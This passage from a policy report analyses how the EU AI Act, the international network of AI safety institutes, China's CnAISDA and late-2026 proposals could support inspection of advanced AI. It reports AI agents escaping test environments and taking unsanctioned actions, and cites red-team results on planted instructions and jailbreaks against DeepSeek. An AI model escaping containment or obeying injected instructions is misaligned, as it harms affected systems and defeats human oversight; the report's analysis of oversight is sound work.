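She was speaking to reporters in Lisbon after the AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions on 6 November. According to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), she said that companies do report incidents, but that the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. It wanted to know how many incidents there had been and which had occurred in Europe. The scientific panel also contributed questions. According to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, published on 25 November, the companies had to list every case in which a model broke containment and explain what they had since changed.

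None of these accounts mentions an evaluation under Article 92, a measure or a fine. More than two months after its first requests, the Commission was still trying to find out what had happened. One reason is that it has to rely on developers' reports. In May, OpenAI's models left their test environment and interacted with RubyGems, a site where programmers share code. The Commission acknowledged that OpenAI had not filed the report the Act requires, according to Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*. Virkkunen thinks companies sometimes don't know what their agents are doing. The Commission has also opened a confidential whistleblower tool, which could reveal cases that companies don't report.

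The Commission was also not ready to run its own tests when its powers began. In September it was still building secure environments for testing the most advanced models, according to etailment. The British institute took five months to build Zero Energy alone, so the Commission may need outside experts for any difficult evaluation in the near future.

### Models outside the Act's reach

The Act regulates products, so the Commission's powers depend mainly on whether a developer places a model on the European market. For a treaty inspector, the main cases are these:

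| Model | Can the AI Office inspect it? |
|---|---|
| On sale in Europe or free to download there | Yes |
| Still in development, for later release in Europe | Disputed |
| Escaped from a test and affected Europe | Yes, in the Commission's view; some lawyers disagree |
| Released only outside Europe | Probably not |
| Used only inside the company that built it | Generally not |
| Built only for military or national security use | No |

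The power in the first row gives the Commission some reach over Chinese developers. A Chinese developer that wants European customers has to answer the same questions as an American one. The American centre can test Chinese models whose weights are public, but it can't make the developers explain how they trained the models.

The Commission's power to inspect models still in development is less clear. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reports that the Commission can evaluate models before their release. The Commission told Soares that a developer's duties cover a model's whole life, from the start of its main training run. But Article 2 of the Act exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. These rules are compatible if the duties to assess and reduce risks begin with training for models that the developer later releases.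 Even so, a developer could argue that the AI Office has no right to see a model until its release date, which would be too late for a treaty meant to stop dangerous models before release.

The Commission's powers were a month old when Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 only in the United States. The model was not on the European market, so the Commission could hardly have demanded it as a product on that market. The American government can therefore put a model largely beyond the reach of European law by restricting its release to the United States. *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?*, an AFP report in The New Indian Express, cites an unnamed EU official who admitted that delays like the one over the first Mythos model could happen again.

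The Commission's strongest penalty, ordering a company to withdraw a model, would also apply only in the EU. The company could go on selling the model elsewhere and training its successor. A treaty to halt development would need an order that applies everywhere.

**Models kept in-house.** The Act's preamble says that the duties should not apply to a company's own model if it is used only for internal processes that aren't essential to a product or service for others, and nobody's rights are affected. Suppose a developer trains model A with 10^26 FLOP, ten times the threshold, and uses it only to design model B, which it sells in Europe. The AI Office can inspect B. It might learn of A from the records of B's development, and it could argue that A was essential to B. But if the developer never releases B, or sells it only in America, the Office has no clear right to ask about either model.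 This is the most serious gap for a treaty on superintelligence, because a company could keep its most capable model for its own AI research.

Article 2 also excludes AI systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes. If a company sells a model both to an army and to the public, it still has duties for the public version. Under present law, the Commission could not inspect purely military models, even in EU member countries.

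### Sharing findings with other institutes

Article 78 requires the Commission to protect trade secrets and other confidential information it obtains through enforcement. It may exchange such information with "regulatory authorities" of countries outside the EU if they have agreed to keep it confidential. Neither the British institute nor the American centre is a regulator, so neither seems to qualify. The Commission might still give its findings to a foreign ministry or agency that does regulate AI, and it can publish results that contain no secrets.

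The Commission's part in the network's 2025 tests did not raise this difficulty, because the AI Office ran cybersecurity tests on openly released models and needed no confidential information. If the Commission ever uses its legal powers to evaluate an unreleased American model, the British institute might learn less from the Commission than it does from the developer. A treaty could solve this by naming the institutes as permitted recipients of confidential information.

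### Whether the Act suffices for rogue agents

Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesman, told AFP that the rules are "fully fit for purpose" and that the Commission can enforce them from the testing phase onwards against any developer that loses control of a model in a way that affects the EU's internal market. An official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* gave a slightly different account, saying that the Commission would not apply the rules during testing but that they would begin to apply once a model got out and affected the European market, as in the Hugging Face case.

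Four members of the European Parliament, including Brando Benifei, who led Parliament's negotiations on the Act, reply that the rules do "not apply to the research, testing or development phase". They also object that the EU shelved a plan to make it easier to hold AI developers liable for harm. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher in Brussels, told Soares there was no clear consensus on how the AI Office's powers apply to unreleased models.

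The text gives the Commission one argument, which is that the exemption for testing doesn't cover tests "in real world conditions", and an agent that attacks a real company is operating in the real world. But the Act defines such tests as deliberate trials of a system for its intended purpose, and an escape is neither deliberate nor what the system is meant to do. Judges might still side with the Commission, because otherwise a developer would owe fewer duties for a model that escaped than for one it sold. OpenAI and Anthropic have signed the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models, which commits them to report serious incidents and reassess their risks afterwards. The Commission could rely on that commitment while the legal question stays open.

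Even if the Commission is right, its power over a model in testing begins only after the model has done something in Europe. Harshvardhan Pandit of Trinity College Dublin thinks the more important question is how to prevent the next incident. A company can say that it has shut down the model involved and moved to another. Pandit suggests that regulators could require developers to restrict models' internet access until they have fixed the safety problems. The British institute did something similar after its own accident.

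Benifei thinks the Act anticipated agents going rogue and that the AI Office has strong powers, but he wants the office to have more staff and political support. Earlier in 2026, about 40 of the office's 140 staff worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe. AFP later put the total at around 125. The British institute, which has no law to enforce, has over 100 technical staff. In the autumn, Finland and Estonia asked for an independent European capacity to evaluate the most advanced models, and Hungary proposed a team of evaluators with security clearance, according to Calea Europeană's *UE are nevoie de un plan de intervenție în cazul incidentelor grave*.

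More staff would not remove the political difficulty. The EU official who spoke to AFP admitted that the Union may hesitate to use its full powers against American companies, because Europe depends on American technology.

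## China outside the network

China has never belonged to the network. It has set up its own body to deal with foreign institutes, and in September 2026 it agreed with the American government to hold a direct dialogue on AI. The European Commission can question a Chinese developer that sells its models in Europe, but a treaty on superintelligence would require inspections inside China, which no member of the network can carry out.

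### Whether anyone invited China

China attended the Bletchley Park and Seoul summits, and at Seoul the Chinese company Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) signed a set of voluntary safety commitments. But China did not sign the Seoul Statement or help found the network, as DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* points out.

There seems to be no public record of a formal invitation to China. The closest thing to an official answer came in September 2024, two months before the launch, when Gina Raimondo, the American commerce secretary, said the hosts were "still trying to figure out exactly who else might come in terms of scientists". According to ABC News' *Biden administration to host international AI safety meeting in San Francisco*, she thought every country should be able to agree on preventing the use of AI in nuclear weapons and bioterrorism. So the hosts had not ruled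 out Chinese scientists as guests, but Raimondo did not address membership.

One practical obstacle was that China had not yet named a national institute, as ChinaTalk's *Where's China's AI Safety Institute?* noted in the week of the launch. This can't be the whole explanation, because Australia and Kenya joined without one. Adan and colleagues had treated whether to include China as an open question about the network's structure. The members have apparently never answered it in public, although the American centre now says it takes part partly to counter "authoritarian influence".

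### The Chinese counterpart

The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) held its launch event at the Paris summit in February 2025. The summit's programme described it as the Chinese equivalent of an AI safety institute, according to DigiChina. It is a coalition of existing bodies, and its Chinese name means "network". Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance's *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure* (2026) lists the founders:

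- Tsinghua University and Peking University
- the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory and the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute
- the Institute of Automation of the Chinese Academy of Sciences
- two research bodies linked to the industry ministry: the China Center for Information Industry Development and the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT).

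*How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) gives the fullest account of the association. It found that the association's main job is to represent China abroad and advise the government. Unlike the British and American institutes, the association does not test models itself, and it had no staff or budget of its own. *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, which the same three people published in AI Frontiers later that year, found no change, although by then an official of China's economic planning agency had confirmed that the government backed the association.

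The association's leading figures have influence and take the dangers of AI seriously. Andrew Yao, the only Chinese winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, told a conference in Shanghai in 2024 that "if we don't do anything, we are going to be eliminated". Xue Lan advises the State Council, China's cabinet. Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, has been the association's main public voice. Singer and colleagues nonetheless suspect that the government puts economic growth first and supports the association mostly because it wants a part in international discussions.

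The association's founding document goes further than the network's mission statement in one respect. It proposes early warning thresholds for AI systems that may threaten human survival, and calls for the international community to be able to "curb the proliferation and operation of dangerous models". The network's founders wrote nothing about stopping a model. But curbing proliferation is hard to reconcile with leading Chinese developers' habit of publishing their models' weights, since nobody can curb the spread of a file that anyone may copy. When the association was launched, Fu defended open models, granting that they may be easier to misuse but arguing that openness also makes problems easier to find.

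In July 2025, the association also reissued a set of company safety commitments that closely resembled the promises developers made at Seoul. A Chinese industry alliance had first issued them in December 2024 with 17 signatories, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent, but DeepSeek was not a signatory to the reissued version. According to AI Frontiers, none of the Chinese companies that signed the Seoul commitments had fulfilled them.

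Some of its member institutions do test models. In 2025 the Shanghai laboratory and Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety, published a framework for managing the risks of advanced models, and tested Chinese and foreign models against it. The laboratory used Inspect, the British institute's software. CAICT and BAAI also run tests, some for dangers such as help with chemical weapons and others for answers that would embarrass the Chinese government. Singer and colleagues say the quality of this work is sometimes unclear.

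### Contacts with the network's members

Singer and colleagues report that the British institute has approached Chinese organisations and that Singapore has worked with BAAI on red-teaming. On 18 July 2026 CnAISDA held a closed workshop on evaluation and standards at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. More than 70 people came, including members of delegations from Britain, the United States, Singapore and South Korea. They discussed whether countries could recognise one another's standards and what role safety institutes should have. Yao argued that trust depends on open methods and reproducible evaluations, which is similar to the advice the network had published that month. The organisers do not name the foreign guests' employers, so it is unclear whether the institutes themselves attended.

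American law makes closer cooperation difficult. In March 2025 the United States put BAAI on its Entity List, which forbids organisations under American jurisdiction to trade with a listed body or transfer technology to it. Conversation is still legal, but in technical discussions it is not always clear what counts as a transfer. An American tester who wanted to share code with the association would have to make sure that none of it reached BAAI, one of the association's founders.

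### Testing Chinese models without asking

Members of the network have learned far more about Chinese AI by downloading it. President Trump's AI Action Plan directs the American centre to publish evaluations of advanced Chinese models, and the British institute tests them on its own initiative. The main results so far are:

| Published | Model | Tester | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 | American centre | Best American model solved over 20% more hacking and software tasks |
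| December 2025 | Kimi K2 Thinking | American centre | 40% on the Cybench hacking test, against 73.5% for GPT-5 |
| May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | American centre | About 8 months behind the best American models |
| July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | American centre | Blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than American models |
| July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | British institute | 4 to 7 months behind in hacking |
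| July 2026 | Kimi K3 | Both | Well behind the best American models in hacking |

The first of these evaluations, in 2025, compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely as those built on leading American models to follow malicious instructions planted in their work. When testers used a common trick to get past its safeguards, the same model answered 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

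A treaty body would want figures like these. But the evaluation also covered prices, download numbers and how often a model repeated misleading claims that favour the Chinese Communist Party. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, called it a test of "American vs. adversary AI" and said that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". This framing makes the findings less credible abroad, because the centre also has orders to help secure American dominance and had made safety results part of a sales argument. The numbers may still be right. Chinese researchers have the same models and could repeat the public tests, though not the private ones.

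In DeepSeek's own tests, DeepSeek V4 Pro matched American models that were about two months old. CAISI (2026) estimated that it was eight months behind. The centre fixed its list of benchmarks in advance, so it could not pick benchmarks on which DeepSeek did badly. Two of the tests were not public, so developers were less likely to have trained on them. The centre ran the model on cloud chips and reproduced one of DeepSeek's published scores to check that it had set the model up correctly.

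On the centre's common scale, GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro 800. Since 400 points mean ten times the odds of solving a task:

- Odds ratio: 10^(460 ÷ 400) ≈ 14
- Expected success of GPT-5.5 on a task that DeepSeek V4 Pro solves half the time: 14 ÷ 15 ≈ 93%

DeepSeek wanted to look strong, so an outside test was a check on exaggeration. A treaty limit would give developers the opposite incentive.

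UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* measures the gap between open-weight and closed models by finding a closed model with a similar score and counting the months between the two release dates. On 70 short hacking tasks, with five attempts at each, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best models released four months before it. On a simulated attack on a company network, it got as far as a model almost seven months older. The gap had been six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025.

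The range of four to seven months understates how far DeepSeek V4 Pro lagged in the simulated attack. It was five months behind on the short tasks, but in the simulation it did worse than a model released seven months earlier that was not among the leaders in hacking even then. The institute gives the simulations less weight because it has only a few of them. It also thinks its set-up slightly underestimated the open models, since it made no special effort to get the best performance from them. It does not claim that open models will repeat the large jumps that closed models made in April 2026.

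The American figure of an eight-month gap and the British figure of five months for the same DeepSeek model don't contradict each other, because the American figure covers five subjects and the British one covers only hacking. But governments that wanted to base a rule on the gap would first have to agree on which subjects it should cover.

The two institutes tested Kimi K3 jointly before its developer, Moonshot AI, had published the weights. Because of how the model was hosted, they ran only some of their hacking tests, and their estimate of its overall ability rests on a single benchmark of 41 tasks. Each task involves a real flaw in the software that runs web pages in the Chrome browser. According to NIST, K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. K3 never reached the most serious outcome, in which the attacker can run any code on the target, while the strongest models reached it on an average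 of 20 of the 41 tasks. In the simulated company network, K3 got to step 17 of 32 on average, and the strongest American models got to step 28.5. K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, and its safeguards did not stop it from trying.

TechInformed reports that Moonshot released the weights afterwards. The Decoder discusses the scores alongside an accusation by Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, that Moonshot had "distilled" Anthropic's technology, or trained a model on the answers of a stronger one. The centre's senior staff were reportedly to answer to Kratsios and one other official from the autumn. Without the joint British signature, a Chinese reader would therefore have only the word of an office close to Moonshot's accuser.

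### Why this works only for published weights

A tester with the weights can run a model on its own computers, as often as it likes, without the developer's permission or knowledge. It can also remove the safeguards, which "can be circumvented when self-hosted", according to CAISI's report on GLM-5.2. A tester without the weights has to use the developer's service or find another host, and can do only what that provider allows.

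Even when foreign testers have the weights, they usually test too late for a treaty meant to prevent dangerous releases, and they can test only what the developer chose to publish. Suppose a Chinese company keeps a model as good as the best American one for its own research and publishes a smaller model that is six months behind. The testers would correctly report a six-month gap for the published model, but their governments might wrongly conclude that China was six months behind. The American centre's trend lines compare publicly released models, so they can't rule out a better unreleased one.

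The supply of open Chinese weights may also shrink. Titles in Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* newsletter mention a staged release of GLM-5.3 in September 2026 and new Chinese export controls on AI in October. Concordia AI described the controls as "not the end of open weight", but the Chinese government could still end foreign testing of future models with a single rule.

Chinese researchers have less to test. They can examine open American models and the closed ones available through public services, but they have no access to a model as restricted as Anthropic's Mythos 5.1. If China restricted its best models in the same way, neither country could examine the other's.

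### The dialogue between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China began an AI dialogue in May 2026, when Trump visited Beijing, and agreed on its form when Xi Jinping visited Washington in September. They planned regular talks about the risks and benefits of AI, with the next round by November, and a separate channel for reporting incidents. The White House said the channel should help calm serious incidents. But according to InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026), the White House did not specify which incidents would justify using the channel, what each side would tell the other, or when the channel would open.

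The US and China had trouble even with the name of their talks. The White House calls them the US–China Super Intelligence Dialogue. China's foreign ministry said it "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, but did not confirm Trump's claim that Xi liked the term.

In November the agenda moved closer to the institutes' work. Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said in New York that he expected the two sides to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release". According to Reuters' *US, China must stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation, rivalry* (2026), he also wanted the dialogue to prevent misunderstandings, and warned that the two countries' interests would not always coincide. Exchanging testing methods would be a modest but useful beginning, because each government could learn how the other elicits and grades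 a model's abilities without either showing the other its models.

Trump and Xi then met in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Asian and Pacific leaders. Xi called for closer coordination to keep AI under human control. Trump told the summit that AI was almost entirely positive but needed care, and that the United States would not allow "globalist" regulation of it. Two months after the agreement on the incident channel, negotiators still had to settle its details, according to Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA para manter a IA*. Trump and Xi expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

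An incident channel relies on each government to report honestly on itself. If an American company's agent escaped from a test and broke into a Chinese hospital's network, China would be less likely to mistake the accident for an attack if the American government called Beijing at once. But the American government may not know about the incident. The British institute took three days to notice its own agents' misbehaviour in July, and the European Commission learned of some incidents from the press. The government may also prefer to stay silent if nobody has traced the agent. Neither side would use the channel to announce a secret training run.

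The published descriptions of the dialogue mention neither the American centre nor CnAISDA. The talks on testing will not produce anything a treaty could use unless people who test models join them.

### The supply-chain declaration

On 15 November, four days before the Shenzhen meeting, the United States and nine other countries signed the San Francisco Declaration on the Secure Foundations of Enduring Prosperity, part of the American-led Pax Silica initiative. According to Anews, the signatories want to protect the technologies and infrastructure behind advanced AI and reduce excessive dependence on single suppliers. They will set up working groups on innovation, AI adoption, supply chains and security.

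Six of the signatories are in the network: Australia, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. The others are India, Israel, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates. An American official expected the European Commission, Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden to sign soon afterwards.

The declaration is not about testing models, but it could help with detection, because an inspector tracking chips from the factory would need the cooperation of the countries that make chips and chipmaking machines. It also ties more than half of the network's members to an economic group without China that decides jointly which suppliers to trust. Chinese officials could reasonably ask whether an inspector drawn from those governments was looking for treaty violations or for trade secrets.

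### Allies first, or rivals from the start

There are good reasons to begin with a small group of allies. The members are already cautious about sharing test results with one another, and they would probably share less if China were a member. The United States might also have left a network that included China. A small group of allies can agree on methods more quickly and then publish them. The Shanghai laboratory's use of Inspect is evidence that Chinese researchers will adopt a good tool without a treaty. Singer and colleagues go further, suggesting that safety ideas that spread through each country's own institutions may last longer than a rigid international framework.

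That is a plausible account of how ideas spread, but governments want inspectors to check whether those who adopt a rule also obey it. Chinese companies copied the Seoul commitments and then did not fulfil them, and compliance elsewhere was patchy too.

Leaving China out also does more harm the longer it lasts. Unlike the seismic experts of the Cold War, the network's members are settling their methods without the rival side, so China would later have to accept their choices or reopen them. China is meanwhile building its own institutions. At a 2025 summit, Xi promoted a World AI Cooperation Organisation, probably to be based in Shanghai (Dawn, *China's Xi pushes for global AI body at Apec summit*). Within about six weeks in the summer of 2026, the G7 and the United Nations held separate meetings on AI while China prepared its own (Brookings, 2026). If the network and China each develop their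 own tests, a future treaty body will inherit two sets of scores and two groups of testers who have never worked together.

A treaty could do without a neutral inspector if it paired inspectors from rival states, as Scher and colleagues propose. But China would still need to supply inspectors. CnAISDA has diplomats and eminent scientists but no testers of its own. As a coalition, it has let the government avoid choosing among the institutions that do have testers. China's own arrangements are therefore also an obstacle, and admitting China to the network would not remove it.

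A joint test of published models would be an easy first step. The network's pilot used an American open-weight model. A new round could add a Chinese one, such as GLM-5.2, and have the Shanghai laboratory run the same tasks as the British and Singaporean institutes. Nobody would have to reveal an unreleased model, and harmless tasks would be enough. Singapore has already worked with a Chinese institution and could host the test. American lawyers would have to decide what their side may share, and the scores would probably differ at first, as they did among the three allies in 2024.

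## Proposals of late 2026 for international testing and oversight

In autumn 2026, governments, scientists and companies made several proposals for checking advanced AI across borders. Only the Paris Call of 9 November clearly gives the network a role, which is to make test results easier to compare. For inspection, the proposals rely on a new institution, national authorities or outsiders whom developers agree to let in.

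### A new institution

On 22 September, 20 countries issued a joint statement on AI at the UN General Assembly. *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI* (Karadeglija, 2026) reports that they want UN members to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, "enable verification" and convene states when models cross capability thresholds. Such an institution would be closer to a treaty inspector than anything the network's members have agreed among themselves. But the signatories propose only to explore the idea, and "enable verification" could mean anything from inspecting data centres to recommending methods for others to use. Of the seven signatories that Karadeglija names, only Canada belongs to the network.

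Three weeks later, on 13 October, around 400 scientists from 34 countries published an open letter asking for an international body with a narrower job. They included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI. According to Report's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* (2026), a summary of a Reuters story, the body would set standards for containment (keeping a model from reaching systems outside its test environment). It would also keep a registry of serious security incidents, which the scientists think should eventually be public. Models with advanced hacking abilities would at first be "air-gapped" (disconnected from outside networks) and placed under independent oversight. The scientists consider voluntary commitments by companies insufficient. Six American companies had signed a voluntary accord at the White House in September, but it had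 no formal means of enforcement.

The scientists' demands apply to organisations that test such models as well as those that develop them, so the institutes would also be inspected. An air gap would have prevented the British institute's July accident.

Containment is also easier to inspect than a model's abilities. An inspector who visits a test site can check the cables, wireless equipment and logs without having to test the model. The company would have to admit inspectors but could keep the model's weights private. But this works only at sites the inspector knows about, and the air gap has to end when the company wants to sell the model. Somebody must then decide whether the model is safe to connect, which is nearly the same decision as whether to release it. The scientists' proposal, as Report describes it, leaves open who would decide and what would happen to a company that refused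 to comply.

The registry would need a rule for counting incidents. The British accident could count as one incident, ten (one for each run that went wrong) or 19 (one for each unsanctioned action). Without a common rule, an institute that listed every action would look far worse than a company that reported a similar accident as one incident.

Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission vice-president, had told Reuters a few days earlier that the EU's AI Act was enough to deal with rogue AI systems. But lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers models still in testing, the stage that worries the scientists most.

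### Britain and Canada

Also on 13 October, Britain and Canada renewed their 2024 partnership on AI security. According to the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026), the two governments will develop compatible security standards, share information about advanced models and hold regular exchanges on testing methods. They will also explore staff exchanges and "coordinated evaluation activities". The announcement does not mention the network, although both countries belong to it and Britain coordinates it.

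The two governments plan to share sensitive reports through the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States. Six of the network's ten members are outside that alliance: the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore and South Korea. The plan is a sensible way to protect dangerous details, and it resembles Thurnherr's suggestion of sharing them with a trusted ally. But the findings that matter most to a treaty would pass through a channel that China has good reason to distrust.

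The partnership gives neither institute new access to models or any power over developers. It could still increase the number of capable testers. The Canadian institute does not seem to have run a model in the network's joint exercises, and it could learn by working alongside the British one.

### The Paris Call

On 9 November, President Emmanuel Macron of France brought together about 50 political leaders, company executives and researchers, many of them by video. Afterwards, governments and developers signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The full text, in Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), contains these commitments:

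- **Evaluation.** The signatories will set up a common framework for testing advanced models and managing their risks, including cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control. They "recognize the role" that existing networks, including the institutes' network, can play in making methods and results "more comparable and accessible".
- **A public directory.** They will publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format and create a shared repository, which could also hold testing tools and red-teaming protocols.
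- **Oversight.** Developers will comply with safety standards that "competent national authorities" set or recognise, with independent outside evaluation.
- **Shutdown.** Developers will build mechanisms to restrict, pause or shut down their models, including during training and internal use.
- **Reporting.** The signatories will work to share timely information about serious incidents, and will explore whether a "cooperation mechanism" would help. Governments will offer whistleblowers confidential channels.

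The directory is the most useful of these for the network's present work. But bare scores would mislead readers, because a score can depend heavily on the prompts, as the institutes found in their pilot exercise. The standard format would have to include the prompts, settings and grading method, as the network's July 2026 guidance recommends. The restriction to "non-sensitive" findings will probably exclude most results on biological weapons, which a treaty inspector would need most.

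The promise of access is weak. Developers will support evaluation by "qualified independent evaluators" only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and "consistent with existing practices and arrangements". A company could cite that last phrase if the American government again asked it to keep a model from foreign testers. The signatories did not say who counts as qualified. Cavanaugh and Camilleri propose that Britain's national accreditation service certify private testing firms against requirements that the British institute would help to write. If the network's members recognised one another's certificates, "qualified" would have the same meaning for all of them.

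Unlike European law, the shutdown commitment covers models that a company uses only internally. But the developer would decide when to use the mechanism, and outsiders might not check that it works.

The whistleblower channels come closest to detecting undeclared work. Baker and colleagues count such programmes among the few verification methods that could start immediately. But the signatory governments can protect whistleblowers only within their own jurisdictions, and Anthropic and OpenAI are based in the United States, which did not sign.

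The published versions of the Paris Call also differ over the word "verification". The Dutch government's version and the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) include it in a list of matters that urgently need results, but the list in the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) omits it. Canada may have published an earlier draft. Neither version that includes the word explains what would be verified.

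### Who signed

The published lists of signatories also differ. The table compares the Canadian list of 9 November with the Dutch list of the following day.

| | On both lists | On one list only | On neither list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governments | Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands, Norway | Japan, Sierra Leone, United Kingdom (Dutch list) | United States, China, among others |
| Companies | Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, Synthesia | Sakana AI (Canadian list) | Google, Meta, among others |

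The Canadian list also includes four civil society organisations, among them LawZero, which Bengio founded. The three extra governments may have signed a little later, since the Call stayed open to new signatories. Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?* gives some support for Japan's signature, as it lists Japan among the first to endorse the Call. Britain's signature is less certain, because Downing Street's account of the meeting, *PM call with President Macron of France* (2026), doesn't mention signing anything.

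Even if the longer list is right, Britain, Canada, France and Japan were the only ones of the network's ten members to sign. Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, took part in the talks, but his government did not sign. The European Union, the member with the strongest legal powers, may not have attended. The French presidency's list of participants, as given in ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026), includes representatives of the United Nations and the OECD but none of the EU.

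### Whether the Call has teeth

*AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that CeSIA, a French group that campaigns for AI safety, thinks the Call has no means of enforcement, and that the signatories did not agree on shared limits to risk. This is a serious omission for an inspector, which cannot treat a test result as a breach unless someone has set a limit. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) notes that the French presidency's announcement also had no timetable or sanctions.

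Florian Martin-Bariteau, who directs a centre for law and technology at the University of Ottawa, told Global News that he had nothing against the contents of the Call, but said that without regulators to follow up "it will never work", because voluntary standards have not worked in the past.

The two network members that can fine developers for withholding information, the European Union and South Korea, do not appear on the lists. This weakens the argument supporters could make that the Call leaves enforcement to national authorities, which can have real powers. France, Finland and the Netherlands are in the EU, where the Commission already enforces the rules for the most capable models, so the Call adds little there. The Call may be most valuable as a public promise that journalists, customers and legislators can hold a company to, particularly on shutdown and outside testing.

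National enforcement also allows the signatories' oversight to diverge. Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, stressed after the meeting that states could take different approaches to overseeing models, according to Libnanews. That makes agreement easier, but a treaty body would have to decide whether different approaches met the same obligation.

### The G20 and the American objection

The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, told the other leaders on 9 November that AI would be at the top of the agenda when Britain chairs the G20 in 2027. According to Downing Street, he wants to advance work on international AI standards, and he offered the expertise of the British institute.

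The G20 includes China, India and other countries outside the network, as well as all of the network's ten members except Kenya and Singapore. It would therefore be a good place to seek Chinese agreement on how to test a model. But testing standards do not oblige a developer to submit a model. Burnham has not publicly proposed a G20 inspector.

The G20 also works by consensus, so any plan needs American support. At the UN in September, President Trump had rejected worldwide regulation of AI. His position has some logic, because most leading developers are American. An international regulator would mostly regulate American companies, and some of the governments behind it would have rival companies to promote. However, the same objection would apply to any treaty on superintelligence, including one the United States negotiated itself, because each side would have to accept some outside control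 in return for control over the other.

Trump objects to international control, but his officials have been more willing to cooperate on measurement. The American centre did much of the groundwork for the network's guidance, and Bessent wants to exchange testing practices with China. Common testing standards might therefore survive a G20 negotiation, though a right of inspection almost certainly would not while Trump objects to control.

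### A link with the UN's scientists

Rebecca Finlay, who heads the non-profit Partnership on AI, has proposed another way to include more countries. In July, in *AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few* (Finlay, 2026), she suggested linking the institutes' work with the UN's Scientific Panel on AI. The panel has 40 researchers from different regions and published its first assessment on the day she wrote. She thinks the institutes and the panel could together define what to measure and how. She calls the network "one of the most tangible policy innovations" of the AI summits.

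This arrangement would help with reach and comparability. The network's ten members are settling their methods without input from most of the world, and the panel could give researchers elsewhere a say before those methods are fixed. The arrangement would not give anyone access to unreleased models, and findings would have no consequence beyond publication.

Finlay compares AI with aviation, where governments founded the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) in 1944 to replace a patchwork of national rules. ICAO's later practice of auditing the national authorities that oversee airlines, rather than the airlines themselves, may be more relevant to inspection. Similar audits of AI institutes would suit the Paris Call, which depends on national authorities but has nobody to check them. They would also be less intrusive than sending foreign inspectors into a company's offices, but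 would work only in countries whose own authority had real access.

### Evaluators inside the companies

On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed embedding outside evaluators in AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating globally. Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators without waiting for its competitors, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would match it, according to the news agency ANI.

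Evaluators who work inside a company could learn of models that the company never releases, which the Commission and the institutes generally cannot inspect. They could notice such a model while it was still in training, if the company let them see enough of its work. Embedding evaluators is the most promising answer so far to the problem of internal models, at least in companies that cooperate, but it would not help against a government's secret project.

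It is less clear what the evaluators could do with their knowledge. By comparison, the American nuclear regulator has stationed its own inspectors at power plants since the late 1970s. They see the plant every day, but the regulator employs them and can order the plant to shut down. An evaluator who is there at the company's invitation has neither protection, and the company could end the arrangement or limit what the evaluator may publish.

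Governments could strengthen the promise by sending staff from their institutes and giving them a legal right to report what they find. But placing five specialists with each of six developers would take 30 of the British institute's 100 or so technical staff. The American government might also object, since it reportedly asked in September for new models to be kept from that institute.

### British research on verification

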